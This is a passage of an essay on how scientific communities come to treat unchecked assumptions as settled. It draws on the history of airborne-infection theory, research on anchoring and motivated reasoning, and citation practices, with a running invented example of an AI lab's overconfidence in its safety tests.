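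Ellis and Spiegler assume that researchers stop taking their assumptions into account, and their model shows the consequences. They call this feature "admittedly extreme" and defend it by casual observation: economists argue about an assumption when they decide whether to take a study seriously, but those who cite the study afterwards rarely reopen the argument. The model also shows that the last step of the argument above can go wrong in an unexpected place. The community comes to hold a false belief about altruism without ever coming to believe its assumption. Its opinion of how much people want to impress the experimenter doesn't change, and if asked, it would agree that the studies were flawed. A group can therefore remember that it made an assumption and still become certain of a wrong answer, if it leaves the assumption out of its calculations.

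### Chapin and infected air

Medicine offers a well-documented case to compare with the argument and the model. For most of history, European doctors thought many diseases came from miasma, or foul air. Measures based on this theory often worked. As Social Science Space's *There's Something in the Air Part 2 but It's Not a Miasma* (2024) points out, people who paved streets and built sewers to remove bad air also removed sources of germs. In the second half of the nineteenth century, researchers showed that several diseases long blamed on the air spread in other ways: cholera through water, childbed fever on doctors' hands and malaria through mosquitoes.

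Charles Chapin, the superintendent of health in Providence, Rhode Island, drew a general lesson from these discoveries. In *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910), he argued that most contagious diseases spread by "contact infection", in which fresh secretions pass from one person to another by touch, on shared objects such as drinking cups, or in the spray of a cough at close range. If saliva were blue, he wrote, everybody's fingers would be permanently stained. He thought the air mattered much less.

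The main history of what followed is *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). It quotes the conclusion of Chapin's chapter on air, that health workers were justified in discarding airborne infection "as a working hypothesis" and concentrating on contact. One of his reasons was practical. He wrote that he knew from experience that it was impossible to teach people to avoid contact infection while they were convinced that the air was the main danger. Elsewhere in the book, Chapin describes doctors who put on caps to keep germs out of their hair and then went from one diphtheria patient to the next, feeling pulses and examining throats, without washing their hands.

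The difficulty of teaching people is a good reason for a health officer to talk less about air, but it isn't evidence about how infections spread, because people would be just as hard to teach if the air were dangerous.

But Chapin also had evidence, and his chapter on air runs to more than fifty pages. Most people in Providence lived in houses shared by several families. When one family had scarlet fever, only 6.8% of the 4,306 other families in the same houses later caught it. For diphtheria, the figure was 7.2% of 3,667. A study of several thousand deep-sea fishermen and 400 keepers of offshore lighthouses found influenza only among those who had met a sick person or had left shore two or three days earlier. In a Paris children's hospital, doctors put wire screens or low partitions between the beds and were very careful about cleanliness. Over ten years, measles entered the wards 139 times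 and led to 115 further cases, fewer than a third as many as when staff weren't focusing on contact. At the Pasteur Hospital, also in Paris, staff treated 126 measles patients, and no other patient caught it.

Chapin also argued against the best-known evidence for airborne infection, the claim that smallpox hospitals infected people up to a mile away. In 1881 an English investigator had found that smallpox around a London hospital became rarer with distance in every direction. Chapin replied that solid particles soon settle, so the houses nearest a hospital should have by far the most cases, and often they didn't. At Gateshead, the local medical officer had traced 52 of the 56 cases near the hospital to personal contact. Chapin also asked why one patient so rarely infected anybody across the street if a hundred could infect people half a mile away.

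Nearly all of this evidence concerns infection between houses, ships or hospital rooms, and is much less relevant to whether people in the same room infect each other through the air. The Pasteur Hospital's patients had separate rooms, which kept them from sharing air as well as from touching. The wire screens in Paris are better evidence, because air passes through them, but there was still nearly one new case for every arrival, which left many infections to explain. For short distances, Chapin argued mainly that contact was common enough to account for the cases, so no other explanation was needed. But contact could be enough to account for them even if infection through the air was also common.

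He also reported evidence against his own view. Several superintendents of English hospitals had separated patients into cubicles and concluded that measles and chickenpox still spread through the air. A German researcher had found that tuberculosis passed between caged guinea pigs more effectively by air than by contact.

Chapin's caution is easy to miss in later accounts. In his 1910 preface, he called his conclusions to a large extent "merely tentative" and presented them as directions for further study. In the 1912 second edition, he complained that the federal government spent five or six million dollars a year on inspecting meat. He would rather have spent a tenth of it on the "many unsolved problems of sanitation", among which he listed the part that air plays in spreading disease. But in the new preface to the same edition, he wrote that hospital studies had confirmed that air was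 of minor importance, and in another chapter he called the danger from floating particles negligible. He seems to have believed that airborne infection was rare and adopted that belief as a rule for practice, while still wanting somebody to check it.

### The Wellses and the barracks

Chapin's view took time to prevail. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the US Surgeon General still warned of germs carried through the air in small droplets of mucus, and Chicago closed theatres and dance halls until their owners improved the ventilation. But Chapin became president of the American Public Health Association in 1927, and by the 1930s, according to Jimenez and colleagues, most specialists thought airborne infection was unimportant.

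In that decade William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, and his wife Mildred Wells, a physician, began to study it with better methods. William Wells found that drops from the mouth larger than about 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) reach the ground before they dry, while smaller ones dry out first and leave a residue that can float. The Wellses then put ultraviolet lamps high up in school classrooms, where the light would kill germs in the rising air without reaching the children. Far fewer children caught measles and chickenpox.

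Other researchers tried the lamps elsewhere, with mixed results. In hindsight, a plausible reason is that pupils in these later trials also spent hours together in places without lamps, such as school buses, while pupils in the schools where the lamps worked met indoors only at school. At the time, though, the failures seemed to count against the theory, and critics accused the couple of trying to bring back miasma.

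Alexander Langmuir, who ran the epidemiology branch of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) from 1949 to 1969, wrote in 1951 that it "remains to be proved" that airborne infection is an important way for natural diseases to spread. Taken literally, this left the question open, but he and his colleagues interpreted their own results as if it were settled. During the Second World War, researchers had reduced crowding in army barracks to see whether fewer soldiers fell ill. They reasoned that large droplets fall within a short distance, so moving the beds apart should reduce infection if droplets carried it, but should make no difference if the air did. Fewer soldiers fell ill, and Langmuir took this as support for droplets.

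They were mistaken about what to expect from airborne infection. An infected person's breath is most concentrated close to the mouth and becomes diluted as it mixes with the room's air, so people further away inhale less of it. Moving the beds apart should therefore reduce infection under either theory.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher starts with a credence of 0.5 that droplets are responsible for an illness and 0.5 that the air is. She thinks illness has a 90% chance of falling if droplets are responsible and a 10% chance if the air is. When illness falls, Bayes' theorem raises her credence in droplets to 0.9. The same result in a second study elsewhere raises it to about 0.99. But if the true chance is 90% under both theories, her credence should have stayed at 0.5 both times.

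In Ellis and Spiegler's terms, the identifying assumption was that breath immediately spreads evenly through a room. The experiment could tell the two theories apart only under that assumption. Each further study of distance would then make the community more certain without bringing it closer to the truth. In Ellis and Spiegler's model, researchers judge their assumption plausible before they use it, but nothing in the history suggests that the barracks researchers noticed they were making one. Chapin had insisted, in his argument about smallpox hospitals, that anything carried by air must be strongest near its source. Applying the same point to a single room would have shown that the assumption was wrong.

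### From tuberculosis to COVID-19

In 1962 William Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills reported an experiment that did separate the two theories. For two years they piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to a colony of 150 guinea pigs, which had no other contact with the patients. About three animals a month became infected. A second group breathed air from the same ward after it had passed under ultraviolet light, and none became infected. Specialists, who had classed tuberculosis as a droplet disease, accepted that it is airborne.

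After tuberculosis was found to be airborne, researchers did not conclude that the reasoning behind the old classification was unsound. They still took easy infection at close range as proof that other diseases spread by droplets, although the tuberculosis findings had just shown that airborne diseases spread easily at close range too. When smallpox spread through a German hospital in 1970, the investigators concluded that it was airborne only after ruling out everything else, and wrote that they had all been "initially prejudiced" against the idea. Measles and chickenpox were not accepted as airborne until the 1980s, when researchers documented outbreaks among people who had never been in the same room as the patient. No one had asked for comparable proof of droplet transmission. A 2020 review that Jimenez and colleagues cite found no direct evidence that large droplets are the route of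 transmission for any disease.

Researchers also came to use one number for a question it did not answer. Particles smaller than about 5 micrometres can reach the deepest parts of the lung, where tuberculosis begins. Historians of the subject, including some of Jimenez's co-authors, have traced how that figure came to be used as the line between particles that float and drops that fall within a metre or two. In 1934 Wells had put this line at about 100 micrometres, and a drop of that size weighs 8,000 times as much as one of 5 micrometres. The smaller figure was correct for where particles lodge in the lung, but using it for how far they travel made it seem that nearly everything people cough out falls to the floor.

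On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on Twitter that COVID-19 is not airborne, and called contrary claims misinformation. It made an exception for certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat. By July it accepted that airborne transmission was possible outside these procedures but thought it unlikely, and its scientific brief still divided particles by size at 5 micrometres. Later that year it began to recommend ventilation, which helps only against an airborne disease, without explaining the change. On 30 April 2021 it stated that aerosols (particles small enough to float and be inhaled) were important in spreading the virus, but it avoided the word "airborne". It used the word on one page of its website in December 2021. In 2024 it proposed new terms, with "infectious respiratory particles" covering all sizes and no dividing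 line at 5 micrometres.

The delay had practical consequences. Keeping a distance helps to some extent whether a disease spreads by drops or through the air, just as draining swamps to get rid of bad air had helped against malaria. Other measures depend on which theory is true. Jimenez and colleagues write that schools spent billions of dollars on plastic screens between desks, which block flying drops but may make airborne spread worse, when they could have opened windows. Institutions also spent heavily on disinfecting surfaces. Chapin had called the routine disinfection of sickrooms a fetish, and health authorities kept his doubts about airborne spread but not his view that objects seldom spread disease unless somebody has freshly soiled them.

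### How far to trust this history

Several of the main history's authors had taken part in the dispute it describes. Lidia Morawska co-wrote a public appeal in 2020 for health authorities to address airborne transmission. Jimenez, Trish Greenhalgh, Kimberly Prather, Zeynep Tufekci and David Fisman were among those who published ten arguments for airborne transmission in *The Lancet* in 2021. When they write that health authorities rebuffed aerosol scientists and kept them off important committees, they are partly describing their own side. Their method also left room for judgement. They began with sources they already knew, traced the works these cited and the works that cited them, and built a narrative, though they say they looked for studies that would contradict it.

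This matters more for some of their claims than for others. Anyone can check what Chapin wrote, how the guinea-pig experiment worked and what the WHO announced, and the physics of dilution is the same whoever explains it. Their suggestions about motive, such as that officials wanted to save face, are harder to verify, and the officials might give a quite different account.

They also say that Chapin treated a lack of evidence for airborne infection as evidence against it. That criticism is fair for infection within a room but not for infection over a distance. He had looked in places where airborne disease should have appeared, such as lighthouses and shared houses, and had mostly not found it.

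The link between Chapin in 1910 and the WHO in 2020 is the least certain part of this account. Jimenez and colleagues themselves list other reasons why the droplet theory lasted. Its rules were simple to teach. Respirators and better ventilation were expensive, and hospitals would have faced legal and labour disputes if they had to provide them for every COVID-19 patient. Antibiotics and vaccines had made the exact route of infection seem less urgent. Military researchers learned much about airborne germs during the Cold War, but most of their work stayed secret. Any of these might have kept the theory going without Chapin's influence.

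### Applying the test

The first part of the test is whether people dropped the question for reasons other than evidence, and the answer depends on which question one means. Chapin had mainly evidence against airborne infection between houses or across a town, so his readers could reasonably lower their credence in it. Against infection across a room, he had an argument that contact was a sufficient explanation and a wish to make people wash their hands, neither of which should have lowered anyone's credence by much. Because both were called "airborne infection", the evidence about distance seemed to answer the question about rooms as well.

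Some research also continued, unlike in the invented laboratory, where it had stopped. The Wellses worked on the question for decades, and Chapin had asked for exactly that kind of study. Most specialists, however, lost interest in the answer.

The second part of the test is whether later decisions relied on one answer, and they almost certainly did. The barracks researchers relied on it to interpret their results, health authorities to classify one disease after another, and the WHO when it announced as fact that a virus only a few months old did not spread in a particular way.

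The third part is whether adequate evidence arrived in between. For tuberculosis it did, in 1962, and specialists changed their minds. For respiratory infections in general, the new evidence for droplets was mostly that people catch diseases from those near them, which also fits airborne spread. The WHO commissioned a review of airborne spread in 2020, but the reviewers counted only the recovery of live virus from the air as evidence. Nobody had recovered the live pathogen from the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox either. The failure to find live virus should therefore have reduced confidence in airborne spread very little, just as a failed radar search with a 10% chance of finding a mine shaft is weak evidence that there is no shaft.

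The question of infection within a room passes all three parts, although a few people never stopped working on it. In March 2020 the evidence about the new virus was still thin, and announcing that it was mainly airborne would also have been a mistake. But the WHO could have given useful advice without knowing the answer. Even if the credence that the virus spread through the air was 0.3, the possibility deserved a good deal of weight, because opening a window takes so little effort and an outbreak does so much harm.

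## Anchoring and motivated reasoning

By the middle of the twentieth century, most specialists were confident that respiratory infections seldom spread through the air, though they had little evidence either way about spread between people in the same room. Historians can document such confidence more easily than they can explain how it grew in any one person. Psychologists offer two explanations. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later estimates close to a starting number. Motivated reasoning is searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour a conclusion one wants. Suppose that when the year-long study stopped, someone at the invented laboratory thought the safety tests were as likely as not to predict behaviour in real use, and two years later she is nearly sure that they do. She may have anchored on a number she read in a plan, or wanted the tests to work.

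### Experiments on anchoring

In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The right answer was about 35%. Paying people for accuracy made no difference to the effect. Psychologists often measure this effect with an anchoring index, which is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the numbers they saw (the anchors). Here it is 20/55, or 36%. The index would be zero if people ignored the anchor and 100% if they adopted it as their estimate.

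People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same product in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise their estimates enough.

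Anchoring affects experts too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked people to value a house, and varied only the listing price in the information they handed out. EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that one experiment included 54 students and 47 estate agents, and that the agents had nine years of experience on average. Kahneman later put the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. The agents denied that the listing price had influenced them. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment in which the index for agents was 67%.

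A listing price differs from a spin of the wheel, though, because sellers usually know something about their houses. An agent who didn't know the researchers had made up the price had some reason to move towards it, so not all of that 41% is error. The effect may also be much smaller when people spend their own money. Researchers who analysed more than 14,000 home sales found that asking 10 to 20% too much raised the sale price of an average home by only $117 to $163.

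Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the ten that replicated consistently. To test it, they gave people a number that was much too high or too low before asking them to estimate things like the height of Mount Everest.

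In the largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), and it stayed large after they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means someone given a high anchor has about a 72% chance of guessing higher than someone given a low one. But results varied widely between studies. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people had a financial incentive to be accurate, and when researchers tried to counteract it. The wheel of fortune is therefore among the less secure demonstrations, and the 1974 report that payment makes no difference may not hold in general.

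Studies of prices have found similar results. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. *Anchoring in Payment* reports sixteen field studies in which 21,997 people chose how much to pay. Anchors changed what they paid, and low anchors had a larger effect than high ones.

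The cause of anchoring is less clear. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. If so, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. The main alternative is that considering a number brings to mind facts that would fit it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked people's eyes during estimation tasks and concluded that both processes occur. If facts that fit the number come to mind more easily, someone who reads an optimistic figure may later be able to give reasons for it without feeling that she is relying on the number.

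### How a planning figure could act as an anchor

Suppose the laboratory's budget has a line for the share of harmful behaviours that the safety tests catch. Nobody knows the share, so someone copies 90% from an older budget. An engineer would estimate 50% from her own knowledge, but she reads the budget first. With an anchoring index of 40%, her estimate becomes 50 + 0.4 × (90 − 50) = 66%.

If she goes back to what she knows every time somebody asks, she will say 66% every time. Anchoring of this kind moves her once and then stops. For her estimate to keep drifting, she has to start from her previous estimate and be pulled towards the 90 again. After *n* rounds her estimate is then

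90 − 40 × 0.6ⁿ

which gives 66%, 76% and 81% for the first three years. This is more likely to happen once people have dropped a question, because they no longer have the evidence in front of them and last year's estimate is what they remember. Some movement towards 90 might be reasonable if she thinks whoever chose it knew something, but reading the same figure again tells her nothing new. The sums are only an illustration. The experiments described above measured single estimates and didn't follow anyone for years.

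Anchoring can also make a plan look safer than it is. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, though the chance of winning was 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. They seem to have started from the 90% and adjusted down too little. A plan that rests on seven independent assumptions, each 90% likely, has the same 48% chance that all of them are right. Researchers could reasonably set aside each of the seven questions as nearly certain and still be more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

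Treating a question as settled also involves being too sure of the answer. When researchers asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value fell outside in about 30% of cases. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. To test this, they asked one group for values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of being too high, for 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They then showed the median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. Without bias, the second group would have given odds of 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. People who started from their own best guess were surer than people who judged how likely someone else's number was to be too high.

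A laboratory can't easily avoid this by giving the job to someone who resists anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures don't reliably identify who is susceptible.

### The constants of physics

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared the uncertainty ranges physicists had reported with later measurements. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had 98% ranges that missed the best later value, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that missed was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

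The speed of light is the most striking case. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, includes a graph showing that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the range within one standard deviation of the recommended value did not include the value physicists accept now. Such a range should miss about a third of the time, so one miss would mean little. But successive recommendations kept missing, even though they were supposed to account for every source of error, including those that individual experimenters had left out.

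In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman described how an early measurement of the electron's charge anchored later ones. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Feynman noted that later results rose only gradually to the right value. He thought physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, and looked less hard when their number was close to his. On his account, new results stay close to the old one because people check results that disagree with it more thoroughly, which can happen even if nobody adjusts a guess by too little.

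Something similar may have happened with measurements of how far certain particles depart from a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. By the mid-1980s nobody had found out why.

Results can also cluster around a wrong value without anchoring. *Systematic errors in physical constants* (Youden, 1961) points out that experimenters often work out their margin of error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. A fault in the apparatus affects every observation in the series, so the results can agree closely and still be wrong. Weatherson's man with the kitchen scale, likewise, won't discover that his scale is faulty by weighing the coffee a hundred times. Physicists also can't allow for an error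 they have never thought of. The Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva ran for five years before anyone realised that current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing its magnets.

Evidence in *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) partly separates these explanations. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. Some came from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing what result to expect or what the others found, so the laboratories had no earlier number to anchor on. Two laboratories still differed by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty in 12% of these comparisons. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, gaps that large would occur in about six of every ten million comparisons. In nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine,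 where researchers usually have an expected value, they occurred in 2 to 3% of comparisons.

So anchoring on an earlier result can't be the main reason stated ranges are too narrow. (Some of the 12% were blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true figure was about 31.) But Bailey also found that physics measurements agree more closely if they were published around the same time. He attributes this to expectations or to shared methods, and thinks the disagreements in physics would be even larger without the effect of expectations. If he is right, anchoring on an earlier number makes new results agree with it, so that for years nobody notices that the ranges are too narrow.

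### Wanting an answer

Tversky and Kahneman said that the errors they described did not come from wishful thinking. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gives the standard account of errors that do. She argued that people want to be able to justify their conclusions to a neutral observer, so they reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a reasonable-looking case for it. But wanting that conclusion affects which memories they search, which rules of inference they apply and how they judge the evidence, without their noticing.

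In one of her experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men's opinions of the article did not depend on how much coffee they drank. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

*Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, describes an experiment on how long people keep checking a result. Students put saliva on a strip of yellow paper that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. It was ordinary paper and stayed yellow. Ditto and Lopez had told some students that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, so yellow was bad news, and had told others the opposite. Students with the bad result waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and about half of them tested the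 strip again, compared with fewer than a fifth of those with the good result. The students with the bad result also thought of more recent events in their lives that might have affected the test.

For the laboratory, this would mean rechecking disappointing test results but putting pleasing ones straight into the plan. The practice would introduce bias even if no one lied and every recheck was sensible, because the pleasing results would go unchecked.

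After people drop a question, they have fewer new results to treat unequally, but they can still avoid finding out the answer. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a research review by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, uses the term for cases where people know that information is available and would decline it even if it were free. The most relevant example here is Huntington's disease, a fatal illness that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. A genetic test can show almost with certainty whether they have it. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, reports that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. The untested tend to be optimistic about their chances, and they make decisions such as when to retire much as people without the disease do, while people who know they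 have it decide quite differently.

People at risk of Huntington's disease who decline the test, and then plan their lives around one of the possible results, come very close to treating a question as settled. They have left it unanswered for reasons that aren't evidence. Declining the test doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that gathering evidence has no downside, because learning that you will die of Huntington's is terrible in itself. Not taking the test can be entirely reasonable, but the theorem doesn't justify planning one's retirement as if the result had been good.

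Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, described a milder version in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007). In real life, people have to decide for themselves when they have enough evidence, and they can stop looking when the current answer suits them. He suspects motivated stopping when someone has reached a comfortable conclusion but could still quickly and easily check plenty of other evidence. In motivated continuation, the evidence favors an unwelcome conclusion, and the person calls for more, preferably evidence that is hard to get and won't be available soon.

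Yudkowsky's sign is useful because people can check for it without knowing what anyone was thinking. If a laboratory cancels a slow study that occupies four people, that is poor evidence of motivated stopping, because there are obvious honest reasons to do it. If the laboratory also had a year of customer complaints on file and nobody spent an afternoon reading them, that would be stronger evidence, though it could still be an oversight.

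### The case for unbiased updating

Many of these findings have a more charitable interpretation. A person who checks unwelcome news more carefully may be doing so because it is surprising. The test strips make a good example. Suppose a student thinks that 5% of people have the deficiency and that 5% of strips fail to react when they should. If the strip should turn green for healthy people and stays yellow, then by Bayes' theorem

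P(deficient | yellow) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51

If green means healthy and a student's strip stays yellow, it is nearly as likely that the strip was a dud as that she is ill, so she should test again. If green means she has the deficiency, a yellow strip makes her 99.7% sure that she is healthy, and a second test would waste her time. Students with no preference about the result would therefore behave just as Ditto and Lopez's students did.

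The same reply works for people who disagree about politics or science and each find fault with the other side's studies. If I have good reason to believe a drug works, a trial that finds no effect is more likely to be flawed than one that finds an effect, so it is sensible to look for a flaw. People with different priors can therefore read the same studies, treat them unequally and move further apart without anyone being biased. But they have to avoid counting their prior twice. Someone who dismisses a study only because it disagrees with her, and then counts the lack of good opposing studies as further support, makes this mistake whatever she wants to be true.

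This reply is less convincing for some of the other evidence than it is for the test strips. In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez had students judge which of two people was more intelligent, and the students believed they would work with the person they chose. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable person was the less intelligent of the two than to decide that he was the more intelligent. The reply would work here only if the students expected unpleasant people to be stupid. In the caffeine study, women who drank a lot of coffee and felt well could be said to have had their own evidence against the article. But it is harder to explain why that evidence would count only when the illness was serious, unless they thought they would already have noticed a serious illness. Optimism about Huntington's disease may be partly sound, since each healthy year makes it somewhat less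 likely that a person has the gene, but it would take a great many healthy years to justify planning like someone who doesn't have it.

An experiment could settle the matter more directly by making welcome and unwelcome results equally surprising. If people still check the unwelcome ones more carefully, their priors can't be the reason.

### Nine wrong guesses

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, tells a story that both sides of this argument could use. He had three junior alignment researchers, one at a time, play a hard level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players can normally experiment by moving things about, but Arnold asked the researchers to work out a complete plan first and give a probability for each step.

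Each of the three looked at the level for a while and decided that it was impossible unless a certain assumption was true. They said they would not normally have thought the assumption very likely, but they gave it about a 70% chance. It was false. They then found another doubtful assumption that the level seemed to require, gave it 70% as well, and were wrong again. After a third round, all nine assumptions had proved false, and only one person had lowered their estimate, to 60%. If the estimates had been sound and independent, the chance of nine failures would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

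Arnold describes this as slipping sideways into a more convenient world, and it does look like motivated reasoning, since without the assumption they had no plan. But they knew the level had a solution. If a puzzle is designed to be solvable and nothing else seems to work, that is real evidence for the one idea that would. Their mistake may have been to think that they had considered every other possibility. The same argument would be much weaker for a research problem, which isn't guaranteed to have a solution. Anchoring fits too. Someone who has just been wrong at 70% and comes down only to 60% is adjusting too little from a starting number, in this case her own.

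This is only an anecdote. Arnold chose the game and the levels, and he tells the story to make a point about planning. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One got the plan right on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third gave about 50% for each of three attempts and was still surprised by how he went wrong. Nine guesses about a puzzle are weak evidence for the broader charges of motivated reasoning that critics make against alignment researchers.

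### Telling the two apart

In most real cases, anchoring and motivated reasoning predict the same thing, because people tend to put figures they like into their plans. Separating them requires a planning figure that nobody likes. Bratman's builder used one when she assumed that every contractor would charge the top of the range. Suppose she really expected a bill of 200,000 but planned for 260,000 to be safe, and a year later someone asks what she expects to pay. Anchoring would have raised her estimate towards 260,000, even though she would hate to pay that much, while motivated reasoning would have lowered it.

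The two explanations also predict drift in different people. Anchoring, but not motivated reasoning, should affect the laboratory's engineers if they have read the figure of 90% but have nothing to gain from it. A sales manager who wants an early release but has never seen the budget should be subject only to motivated reasoning. If the laboratory then won a contract that paid it for long supervised trials, people who had wanted the tests to be good enough on their own would have a reason to find fault with them, but anchoring would still pull estimates towards 90%.

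Anchoring and motivated reasoning may both occur in the same organization. A manager who is eager to release the system may choose an estimate of 90% because he wants it to be true, and an engineer with no such wish may then anchor on it. An outsider who looked for a motive in the engineer would find none, and might wrongly conclude that her estimate was independent of his.

Mistakes of this kind can happen without anchoring or motivated reasoning. In the history of airborne infection, specialists had hardly any number to anchor on until they took up the 5-micrometre line, and they adopted that one outright. Chapin did have a motive, because he openly wanted people to wash their hands. But the barracks researchers went wrong because they expected breath to spread evenly through a room, and that assumption would have misled even someone who didn't care how influenza spreads.

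Both explanations are also about individuals, while a field is made up of people who have read different things and want different answers. Many of their errors would cancel out if they were independent, but not if everyone has read the same budget. A hundred engineers who would each have said about 50% will now say about 66% on average. Even if their answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of only 1.5, so a survey would seem to rule out 50% with great confidence. This can happen even if no single engineer is confident, because the apparent certainty comes from counting their estimates as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

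Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that as scientists in a field come to share methods, data and collaborators, they understand and trust each other's work more and confirm each other's findings more often. These confirmations feel like growing certainty, but each is weaker evidence because it is less independent of the others. Duede and Evans think this is common, but they argue mostly from general considerations and examples, so how often it happens remains uncertain. If they are right, a field could become certain of an answer just because its members defer to colleagues and cite each other's papers, even if none of them had anchored on a number or wanted the answer to be true.

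## How citation turns hypotheses into facts

A field can also become certain of an answer as its members repeat each other's claims. Researchers can't check everything they rely on, so they cite earlier papers, and they usually paraphrase rather than quote. If each paraphrase is a little firmer than the one before, researchers can come to treat a guess as a fact without anyone having tested it.

### Five types of statement

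In the 1970s the French sociologist Bruno Latour spent about two years watching scientists at work in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation to facts too obvious to mention. The types differ mainly in the qualifications around a claim, such as "may", "we suggest" or the name of whoever made it. The invented laboratory's claim about its safety tests could pass through all five:

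1. "Perhaps the safety tests even tell us something about how systems treat customers." People make remarks like this over lunch, or at the very end of a paper.
2. "A small pilot suggests that the safety tests may predict behaviour in real use, but this needs more study."
3. "The evaluation team reported that the safety tests predict behaviour in real use."
4. "The safety tests predict behaviour in real use."
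5. "The system passed its safety tests, so we can release it." Nobody mentions the claim any more, though the plan depends on it.

At the third stage, a reader can still ask the evaluation team how it knows the claim is true. At the fourth, the reader has nobody to ask, and at the fifth, a newcomer may not notice that the claim could be questioned. The sentence the laboratory's planners wrote belongs to the fourth stage.

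Latour and Woolgar were describing how all facts form, including true ones. Their main case was the chemical structure of TRF, a hormone that Guillemin's group had extracted from animal brains. Researchers began with several possible structures, ruled out all but one, and then stated that one without qualification. Other scientists could use TRF without knowing how anyone had worked out its structure. Guillemin shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. Statements can also move back down the scale when someone raises a new doubt.

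Latour later called the end of this process black-boxing. In engineering, a black box is a device people can use knowing only what goes in and what comes out. Latour argued that once a machine runs well or scientists have settled a fact, nobody needs to look inside, so success hides the work that produced it. Doctors read cholesterol results without thinking about the chemistry of the test, and they would get little done if they stopped to think about it each time.

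Latour and Woolgar went further and wrote that what people call reality is the set of statements they consider too hard to modify. Many scientists and philosophers reject that, and Latour and Woolgar insisted that calling TRF "constructed" did not make it any less solid. This section requires only the weaker point that a claim becomes harder to question as more work relies on it, whether or not it is true.

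So the scale can't separate claims that researchers established by experiment from claims that they only repeated. The word "may" disappears after ten good experiments or after ten careless paraphrases, and the resulting sentences look the same. Somebody has to follow the citations back to tell them apart.

### A protein in muscle

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Many specialists came to think that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up inside patients' muscle fibres and damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated how they reached this view.

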